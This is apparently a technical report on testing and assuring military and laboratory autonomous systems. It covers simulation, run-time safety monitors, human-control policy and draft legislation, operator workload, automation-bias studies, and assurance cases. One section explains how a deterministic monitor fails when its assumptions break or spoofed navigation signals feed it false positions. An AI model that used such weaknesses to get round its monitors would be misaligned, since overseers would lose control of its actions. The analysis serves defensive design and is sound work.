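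The guidebook recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer. A supplier's own simulator can hide the product's mistakes, as can computer-generated test pictures made with the same software as the training pictures.

Testers can also use simulation to choose the live flights. If the simulated drone almost always succeeds in winds below 8 metres a second and almost always fails above 14, testers will learn most from flights between those speeds. The success rate on those flights will be lower than in ordinary use, so it can't be used as a measure of the drone's overall reliability.

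### A chemical identifier in the laboratory

The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover the hypothetical chemical identifier. The department's guidebook on AI is a closer match, but the order of the stages in the autonomous systems guidebook still makes sense for this device. Testers can replay recorded spectra through the software, try the whole device on a laboratory bench, test it on real chemical agents in a sealed chamber, and then give it to crews.

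Suppose the identifier is right on 198 of 200 samples when a clamp holds it 8 millimetres from each one. Firefighters in thick gloves then try it on 200 similar samples, and it is right on 164. The device's logs show that they held it 3 to 20 millimetres away, and that the signal becomes too weak beyond 12. The testers should have caught this in the laboratory, simply by moving the clamp. A plastic spacer on the tip would probably fix the problem better than retraining the model.

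Crews cannot safely practise on nerve agent, so field trials have to use harmless substitutes. These trials can test whether the crew aims the device properly and understands the display, but not whether the device recognises the agent. A specialised laboratory therefore has to test both chemicals at the same distances and temperatures, and through the same containers. If the device detects the substitute at up to 12 millimetres but the agent at only up to 9, the field results will overstate its range for the agent.

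### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The best-known flight trials of a learned controller used the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Programs from four developers flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A safety pilot was aboard to take over if necessary. DARPA had planned to try the programs on a smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more.

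On those first flights, the programs used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's manager reported no major problems but said there were some differences from the simulated results, which he considered normal. DARPA did not publish these differences, so outsiders cannot judge how well its simulator predicted the flights.

The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023 and progressed to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the software began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks only after the team was confident in its safety. The jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, and the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over.

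Those flights are good evidence that a team can safely try learned controllers in a real fighter with pilots ready to intervene, but much weaker evidence that any one controller is reliable. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The team often made changes overnight and swapped between different AI programs, according to Aerospace America. Even if one unchanged system had flown all 21 flights without a failure, that would support a reliability of only about 90% at 90% confidence. The public record also shows little about the AI's skill in combat, because the Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often it won.

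The research has since moved to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are jets that fly alongside crewed fighters but have nobody aboard to take over when something goes wrong. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 some of them flew in formation and practised long-range air combat using software from the company Shield AI.

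### A crash and two boat accidents

On 6 April 2026 one of these jets, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. After a review with the Air Force and a change to the software, the company announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

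The YFQ-42A crashed because of a fault in its autopilot, not in the AI that makes tactical decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot, which handles basic flying, is separate from the "AI pilot" that gives it instructions. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The AI could not have flown a mission with a faulty autopilot, however well it had done in its own tests.

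Connecting the autopilot to a simulator should probably have exposed the fault. An autopilot uses weight and balance to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, so engineers can vary the simulated load and check whether the calculation changes to match. This works only if the simulator's figures come from a different source than the autopilot's, ideally from weighing the loaded aircraft. If both take the wrong weight from the same file, the simulated flight won't reveal the error.

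In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, however, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, argues that the crash supports the service's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. His argument is reasonable for faults that only flight can reveal, especially when the aircraft is over empty desert with nobody aboard, but weaker for faults that engineers could have found on the ground.

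The Air Force is also involving ordinary users early. In the same month, airmen who were neither engineers nor test pilots flew the rival YFQ-44A on several flights to practise deploying and maintaining it. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the service would send its uncrewed jets to the Emerald Flag exercise to test how they work with crewed forces.

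The US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025, which Jeans reported for Reuters that August. During a July test off California, a boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed while the first sits motionless. Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another uncrewed boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

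The Navy and the boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and Jeans does not report that its software caused either accident.

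If the unnamed source is right, engineers should have found the communication faults on shore by connecting the boats' control computers to a simulator. They could have dropped, delayed and repeated messages between the two sets of software and watched how the throttle responded. The collision also called for a range trial with an inflatable hull in a moving boat's path, because a simulation in which every boat works does not test what happens when one stalls. The simpler remedy for the towing accident was to cut power to the engine before anyone attached a rope.

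### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that can take over from the AI, as the X-62A's pilots could. The guidebook describes the monitor as deterministic, meaning the same readings always produce the same response.

Suppose the invented drone must not cross a line that marks the edge of an airport. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the drone's speed and its distance from the line, and works out how much room the drone needs to stop:

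*stopping room = v × t + v² / (2a) + e*

To stop before the line, the drone needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before braking starts, *a* the braking rate and *e* the possible error in position. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a possible position error of 10 metres, it needs 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 metres. When the drone is 70 metres from the line, the monitor disconnects the AI's steering commands and connects a basic braking program. The drone stops, hovers, and then flies home along a route that planners checked before launch.

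Engineers can check this monitor far more fully than the AI. With speeds from 0 to 25 metres a second and distances from 0 to 500 metres, both in whole numbers, there are 13,026 combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. It could not try the AI on every possible picture, because the number of possible 640-by-480-pixel pictures in 256 shades of grey is about 740,000 digits long. Engineers can also prove that the drone will stop in time as long as the delay, braking and position error stay within the assumed figures. Retraining the AI does not change the monitor, so the evidence for the monitor remains valid.

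For this reason, the guidebook accepts weaker certification evidence about the AI when a validated monitor is on board. This makes sense only for the dangers the monitor is designed to detect. The airport monitor does not stop the drone from labelling a farmer's lorry as military transport. A monitor that could catch that mistake would have to recognise vehicles itself, so it would be as hard to check as the model.

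### Where the monitor fails

The proof depends on the assumed figures. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 87 metres to stop and could end up 17 metres over the line. According to the guidebook, defining such limits and checking them during operation is a significant challenge. A trigger distance of 150 metres would be safer, but the drone would then turn back from many places where it needed to work. Testers should therefore count unnecessary switches as well as missed ones.

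The monitor can also receive false readings. If an enemy's false navigation signals show the drone 500 metres inside the line after it has crossed, a monitor that relies on the same signals will do nothing. The monitor needs a separate source of position, such as a camera that compares the ground with a map.

Sometimes every available action is dangerous. The boat that stalled off California was in another boat's path, so even stopping, the obvious fallback for a boat, was unsafe. The hypothetical drone could run low on charge above a crowd. It would then fall if it kept hovering, and hit people if it landed.

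The best remedy is to switch earlier, while a safe action remains. If the drone is 2 kilometres from a clear landing place, draws 200 watts and covers 10 metres a second against the wind, it needs about 11 watt-hours to get there. With a reserve of 10 watt-hours, the monitor should turn it back when its 100 watt-hour battery is down to 21%. But a failed motor may leave no time for this, so the designers must decide beforehand which action is likely to do the least harm.

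The chemical identifier's fallback is to withhold an answer when, for example, the signal is too weak. This is safe while the crew can keep their masks on, but if their cylinders hold 30 minutes of air, they will soon have to decide for themselves what to do.

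## Arranging human control and testing whether it works

A run-time monitor cannot tell a farmer's lorry from a military one. Defence policies leave that judgment to people, whose ability to make it depends on how much time and information the design gives them. A programme office can measure this before it fields the device.

### What the policies ask for

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person's approval for every shot. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that people can exercise this judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic because missiles are approaching has exercised judgment, even though the gun then picks its own targets.

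The phrase suits weapons as different as that gun, which has to fire within seconds, and a drone that can circle while it waits for an answer. But almost any arrangement could satisfy it. Arms Control Today points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so testers have nothing to measure.

Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for the outcome. By this standard, an officer who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour without looking does not have meaningful human control.

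That is a real advantage over the American phrase, but "meaningful" is nearly as vague as "appropriate". The United States has also objected that "control" suggests steering by hand, which can be less accurate than automatic guidance.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon live or set limits beforehand. The policy therefore openly allows people to exercise all their control before launch, which suits a drone that will lose its link to its operator. Critics can fairly object that "involvement" is a weak word, since someone can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

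Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to spend ten minutes searching four square kilometres for tanks, under jamming. American policy could allow this after senior approval, and British policy could allow it if the limits suited the location. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether the commander knew what else was in the area. Testers can check this, so it belongs in the test plan even where no policy requires it.

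In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN convention on conventional weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The states did agree to start developing rules and have two years to draft them, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

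### The Senate committee's attempt at detail

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the American phrase more specific in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The table below lists the main requirements, as Arms Control Today describes them, alongside ways testers might check each one on an armed version of the invented drone.

| Committee's requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
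| Supervision by human operators | At full workload, ask the operator without warning what each drone is doing |
| Means to intervene or terminate | Order the drone to break off 100 times, some of them over a weak link, and time each response |
| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Crash the AI software in flight and have the operator land the drone |
| Adequate monitoring data | Have the operator identify, from the screen alone, which vehicle the drone has selected |
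| Records of target-selection data and logic | Have an investigator who did not see the flight reconstruct the choice from the log |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Stage a near miss and check that a report of it arrives |

The bill's wording is softer than the list suggests. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) applies the design requirements "to the maximum extent practicable" and calls for supervision "when appropriate given system design". A supplier could argue that a drone built to fly under jamming was never designed for supervision. Yet the same section would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which is impossible without a communications link.

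The bill also sorts systems by risk. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 otherwise. AI that is not itself a weapon is Level 2 if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its own mission. The hypothetical reconnaissance drone would probably be Level 2, because it cannot do its job if it misreads vehicles. The same mistake could also kill the farmer, but the Level 2 criteria for non-weapons do not include risk to human life.

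The committee's text makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would rely on DOT&E to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request cuts that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This second ban repeats the phrase that needed defining.

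Part of the text comes from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. His provision would write Directive 3000.09 into law (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The department can rewrite its own directive, as Memorandum 11 has told it to do, but only Congress can change a statute. Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), defines the use of force as *kinetic* force against a target. Jamming a radio or pointing out a lorry to somebody else's artillery would fall outside that definition.

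None of this was law in early December 2026. The full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate committee's. The advocacy group ARI criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight (*Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*), so the Senate's sections may not survive. A later text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), looks like a compromise between the chambers but was still a bill. A programme office can use these requirements now as good engineering practice, but it should wait for the signed version before writing any of them into a contract as law.

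### Approval, veto or limits set beforehand

The main design choice is what the device does when the supervisor does not respond. If a person has to approve each action, the device waits, but if the person has only a veto, it goes ahead. If a commander has set limits before the mission, the device acts within them without needing a response.

For the invented drone, the action might be sending a vehicle's position to an artillery unit. With approval, the operator looks at the cropped picture and presses a button to send the position. A busy operator will delay reports of real tanks, but the drone sends no report without a decision. With a veto, the drone sends the position after, say, 15 seconds unless the operator cancels it, so an operator who looks away for that long has in effect approved everything that came up.

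The same drone can use both designs. A warning to the patrol it is scouting for should probably go out unless someone stops it, because a late warning could get people killed, while a false one would briefly delay the patrol. A position sent to the artillery should wait for someone to approve it.

Limits set beforehand work only if the commander knows what is inside them. Suppose the drone may report military vehicles by itself for ten minutes within a four-square-kilometre area. On the illustrative test sheet, the model labelled 0.9% of civilian vehicles as military. If 30 civilian vehicles are in the area and the errors are unrelated, the chance that the drone reports at least one of them as military is

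*1 − 0.991³⁰ ≈ 24%*

With five civilian vehicles it is about 4%. The commander therefore needs a recent count of the traffic, and the time limit has to be short enough for that count to stay roughly accurate, because an area that was empty at dawn may hold a market by nine.

The same three choices apply to a laboratory instrument that identifies unknown samples. A chemist can sign every result before the laboratory releases it. The software can release each result after half an hour unless the chemist holds it. The instrument can also release results by itself within agreed limits, for instance when the signal is strong, the substance is on a short list and the instrument has just identified a known control sample correctly.

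Limits work better in the laboratory than on the battlefield, because laboratory conditions are controlled and the instrument is checked against the control sample throughout the day. Even so, a chemist should approve any "harmless" result for a sample from a suspected chemical attack, because people will take their masks off based on that result.

### When the link drops

A supervisor can't approve or veto anything when the link to the device is down, so designers have to decide beforehand what the device will do. They first need to decide how long the link must be down before it counts as lost. Radio links often fail for a second or two, and a drone that reacted to every gap would keep interrupting its flight. A drone that waits 30 seconds at 20 metres a second flies 600 metres unsupervised.

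| Response | Reconnaissance drone | Laboratory instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hovers or lands; simple, but it uses up the battery or leaves the drone for the enemy to collect | Pauses at once; a half-heated sample may spoil or give off vapour |
| Return | Flies home on a planned route; saves the drone, but the enemy can send it away by jamming it | Cools down, closes its valves and puts the sample back in its rack |
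| Continue within limits | Searches the agreed area until the agreed time, storing what it finds | Finishes the current sample, stores the result and starts no new one |

The laboratory instrument should usually finish the current sample, provided that nobody outside receives the result until the chemist can see it. The unarmed drone should probably continue too, and return when its time runs out. It can only store pictures while the link is down, so a wrong label harms nobody until the drone is back and somebody reads the report.

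An armed drone is different because it could act on a wrong label before anyone saw the label. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. Under the 2023 version, a weapon designed to do so would count as autonomous and need the corresponding approvals. An armed drone without those approvals should stop searching and return home if it loses contact, even though this lets the enemy defeat it with a jammer.

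Engineers can also trust some of these limits more than others. A run-time monitor can enforce a time limit with a clock and an area limit with reliable position data, but it can't enforce a limit on target type. The time and area limits therefore have to be tight to make up for a target limit that may fail.

Testers should cut the control link in flight to check that the aircraft responds as planned. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy found that a software fault had stopped the drone from following its procedure for returning to base.

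### How much one person can check

Suppose four drones each raise 60 detections an hour, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. The operator's load is

*load = detections per hour × seconds per check / 3,600*

which is 240 × 20 / 3,600, or 1.33. Each hour brings 80 minutes of checking. After the first hour, 60 detections are waiting, and the newest will wait 20 minutes if the operator takes them in order. By then, the vehicle could be 10 kilometres away.

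Three drones would bring the load to exactly 1, which still isn't workable, because detections arrive in bursts and the operator could never make up time lost during a busy spell. If detections arrive at random and each check takes the same time *t*, a standard result from queueing theory gives

*average wait = t × load / (2 × (1 − load))*

With two drones, the load is 0.67 and the average wait is 20 seconds. The check takes another 20 seconds, so an average decision takes 40 seconds. A 15-second veto window would be useless, because the operator could not finish the check in time even with no queue.

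The number of errors that get through depends on the operator's care as well as on the time available. If 5% of detections are wrong and the operator catches 80% of those errors, 1% of all detections are errors the operator misses. If the operator catches only 40%, the figure is 3%. For four drones, that means about two missed errors an hour in the first case and about seven in the second.

An overloaded operator can skip some checks or rush them all. Skipping a quarter of the detections and checking the rest properly catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of all detections are errors that get through. Checking every detection for 15 seconds just fits into the hour, but if haste cuts the catch rate to 40%, that figure rises to 3%. With these figures, skipping is better than rushing, and it is better still to mark the skipped detections as unchecked so that recipients know.

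Better software can reduce the load more cheaply than extra staff. Many of the 60 detections will be the same vehicle seen repeatedly. If the software groups these and leaves 20 vehicles per drone, the operator has 80 checks an hour, or about 27 minutes of work. However, checking detections does not reveal a tank that the model missed.

At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026, witnesses raised the same problem of speed and warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports their warning wherever detections arrive faster than people can check them, but it doesn't show that approval is useless at a load of 0.5.

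### Automation bias in experiments

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and experiments suggest it may be too high. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Half of them also had an automated aid, which they knew to be imperfect, while the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result suggests that the drone's operator, who might spot a missed tank on the live video feed, may watch the feed less carefully because the model is also scanning it.

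Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 main scans. When it was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced and 45% for the very experienced. A chemist who reviews an instrument's suggestions does a similar job, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors.

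*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to a military decision. In a simulated drone mission, over 500 people saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. Changing their minds was partly reasonable, because people who barely saw an image have good grounds to accept a second opinion, and they had no way to know that this one was random. An operator looking at a blurred thermal picture may be in a similar position.

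The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), tested who is most at risk of automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Descriptions of the adviser ranged from highly competent to less competent.

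People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the study compared people with different backgrounds instead of training them. Even so, the findings give reason to worry about a half-day course that teaches operators what the drone can do but little about how it fails.

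In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, whose crews make more of the decisions themselves.

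But people also make fatal mistakes that software did not cause. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Giving people a larger share of the decision helps only if they decide better than the machine in that situation, and this has to be measured.

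One remedy is to ask operators for their own answer before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that interfaces which make people think first reduced overreliance, though users liked them least. The extra step also takes time. If it adds 5 seconds to each check, the four drones produce 100 minutes of checking an hour instead of 80.

### Testing the supervisors

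A programme office can plant errors and measure what share of them supervisors catch. Testers replay recorded flights in which they know the true identity of every vehicle, and supervisors check the detections without knowing which are wrong. Airports already test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into real luggage scans. Some forensic laboratories send their analysts disguised test samples, and a laboratory could use the same method to check the chemist who reviews its instrument's results.

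The planted errors should be mistakes the model has actually made. These often involve blurred or half-hidden vehicles that people also find hard to identify. A supervisor can easily catch a bus labelled as a tank, so a test full of such obvious errors would overstate how well the supervisor catches the model's real mistakes.

Planted errors should also be about as rare as real errors are in service. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A short test packed with errors would therefore overstate the catch rate. Keeping errors rare makes the test longer. At a 5% error rate, a test with 100 planted errors needs 2,000 detections, which take about 11 hours to check at 20 seconds each.

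The sessions need to last as long as a normal watch, because attention fades. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half-hour. Testers should time the whole response, from when a detection appears until the drone carries out the command. They should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, because even a correct veto fails if it arrives late.

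In the hypothetical trial below, ten operators each work two 100-minute sessions on different days, one with two drones and one with four. An answer counts only if it arrives within two minutes.

| Measure | Two drones | Four drones |
|---|---|---|
| Detections shown | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Planted errors caught in time | 76 of 100 | 76 of 200 |
| Correct detections wrongly rejected | 95 of 1,900 (5%) | 114 of 3,800 (3%) |
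| Detections with no answer in time | 2% | 30% |

The operators caught the same number of errors with four drones as with two, so all 100 additional errors got through. On this evidence, the programme office should limit each operator to two drones. The margin of error on the 76% is about 7 percentage points at 90% confidence, and larger if the ten operators differ greatly in skill.

The third row matters as much as the second. With two drones, the operators rejected more correct detections than wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the risk assessment ranked the two errors. Testers should score the model alone, the operator alone and the two together against that ranking, because the operator will sometimes make the result worse.

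### Whether oversight only moves the blame

Critics argue that a human supervisor often protects the organisation more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed systems.

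In 2026, a missile attack on a school in Iran killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report the technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that Maven, the American military's targeting system, selected the building because its information was out of date. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, the mistake began in the data, and an officer who checked the target against the database would have found that it matched. A second approval based on the same data would not have caught the error, but a recent photograph of the playground might have stopped the attack.

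Supporters of human oversight reply that someone must still answer for a death when there is no supervisor. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress is responding to concern about legal and ethical exposure if autonomous weapons kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Supervisors also prevent some harm. Even when catching only 40% of wrong reports, the operator of the four drones stops about five an hour.

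The critics are right about a supervisor who lacks the time, information or authority to say no, but their case is weaker when the supervisor has all three. Which kind of supervisor a programme has created is largely a matter of fact that the trial with planted errors can establish. If the programme office knows that operators catch 76% of errors with two drones and 38% with four, and a commander assigns four anyway, the test record and duty roster point to the commander when a wrong report gets through. The records of target selection in the Senate committee's text would also help, by preserving what the operator could see at the time.

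Neither record will protect the operator unless investigators look at it, so the programme should establish before anything goes wrong that they will. It can also write down who sets the number of drones per operator, who may raise it in an emergency, and that an operator who vetoes a correct detection in good faith will not be punished. Without that last promise, operators will learn to choose whichever response is less likely to get them punished.

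## Assembling the evidence and deciding to field

By the end of testing, a programme office has test sheets, trial logs and records of how many of the device's errors its supervisors caught. The official who has to approve the device for use cannot read all of this, and a long list of passed tests does not show whether anyone tested the right things. Someone has to turn the results into an argument that the official can check.

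### An assurance case for the chemical identifier

An *assurance case* is a structured document that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and names the remaining doubts. The British offshore industry formally adopted one form, the safety case, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that an assurance case usually starts with one top claim, divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and states its assumptions openly.

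The top claim has to name the users, the use and the conditions, because nobody can check a claim as broad as "the identifier is safe". For the invented chemical identifier, it might be: trained decontamination crews can safely use the device, within its operating limits, as one of two checks before they take off their masks. Three smaller claims support it, with evidence that is also invented:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
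|---|---|
| Detection: the device recognises at least 99% of listed nerve agents | It missed 1 of 388 separately prepared samples of real agent in a sealed chamber |
| Handling: crews hold it close enough to the sample | In 200 readings by gloved firefighters, a new spacer kept it within 8 millimetres; in the chamber it detected agent at up to 9 |
| Masks: crews do not unmask because of a harmless reading alone | In 40 exercises with a planted false reading, 38 crews waited for the other check |

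One doubt remains because all the nerve agent came from a single laboratory, and agent made elsewhere may contain impurities that change its spectrum. The case records this doubt and names the person who will obtain samples from another laboratory. It also records that the programme office wants to go ahead anyway because the crew's other check uses chemical test papers instead of a laser, so the same impurities are unlikely to make both checks fail.

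*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar method for American defence, in which a programme plans its claims, gathers evidence for them and keeps the evidence current after fielding. According to the paper, clear and consistent requirements would save more time than any other part of the method. This is plausible, because a supplier who sees the mask claim at the start can plan the exercises early instead of discovering the gap a month before delivery.

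### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer can begin by checking the structure of the assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tests language models as reviewers of assurance cases, and its criteria include checking for unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. If the supplier has attached the certificate that the identifier will not ignite flammable gas, it supports none of the three claims, so the reviewer would ask the supplier to add a claim about explosions or remove the certificate.

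One miss in 388 trials is just enough to support a detection reliability of 99% at 90% confidence. But the reviewer asks for the results by temperature and finds that only 44 of the samples were at −10°C, and that the miss was one of them. One miss in 44 supports a reliability of only about 91% at the same confidence. The programme office has to test more cold samples or limit the claim to warmer conditions.

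The mask claim has a similar weakness. The programme office might argue that if the device misses 1% of threats and 5% of crews unmask when they should not, only one threat in 2,000 leads a crew to unmask because of a wrong reading. But two failures in 40 exercises are consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, which raises the figure to one in 770. The calculation also assumes that device misses and crew errors are unrelated, although both are more likely when a crew is rushed on a freezing night. If the exercises took place a week after training, they are also weak evidence of how a crew will behave after seeing the device give a hundred correct answers in a row.

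A hostile reviewer would also consider an enemy who knows how the identifier works and hides the agent in a powder that masks its spectrum. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that adversaries and unexpected field conditions can undermine assurance arguments based on testing alone. The programme office could hire chemists to try to fool the device, but they might miss a method that an enemy might use. This is another reason to keep the second check.

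This kind of attack matters because the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's review for the British government found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

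### Risk ratings and named officers in Britain

A British Army team that wanted the identifier would follow JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The team would have to assess ethical risk at the start, and again whenever a change to the project could affect it. The assessment covers the ministry's five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The team would list everyone the device affects, including casualties and people whom a false alarm forces out of a hospital, and weigh the harm to each group against the benefit.

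The team then combines the likelihood and impact of the risk into a rating, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

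AI that contributes to the use of force, or that is novel and contentious, gets special attention. The team must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

The rating uses *residual* risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This makes sense for a safeguard such as a fuse, but the identifier's main safeguard is a rule that crews must not unmask because of one harmless reading. The team might rate the risk as severe without the rule but moderate with it, in which case the Army itself could approve the device. The rule would then have moved the decision down two levels even though two crews in 40 ignored it, so the approving official should see the exercise results along with the rating.

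JSP 936 contains no scale of dependability. It requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and leaves the risk owner to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Civil rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and European documents on AI assurance and finds that they call for testing but leave providers and public bodies to choose many of the measures and thresholds. Some freedom is unavoidable, since no single pass mark could suit both a nerve-agent detector and a maintenance assistant. But it also means two risk owners could look at the same identifier and reach opposite decisions.

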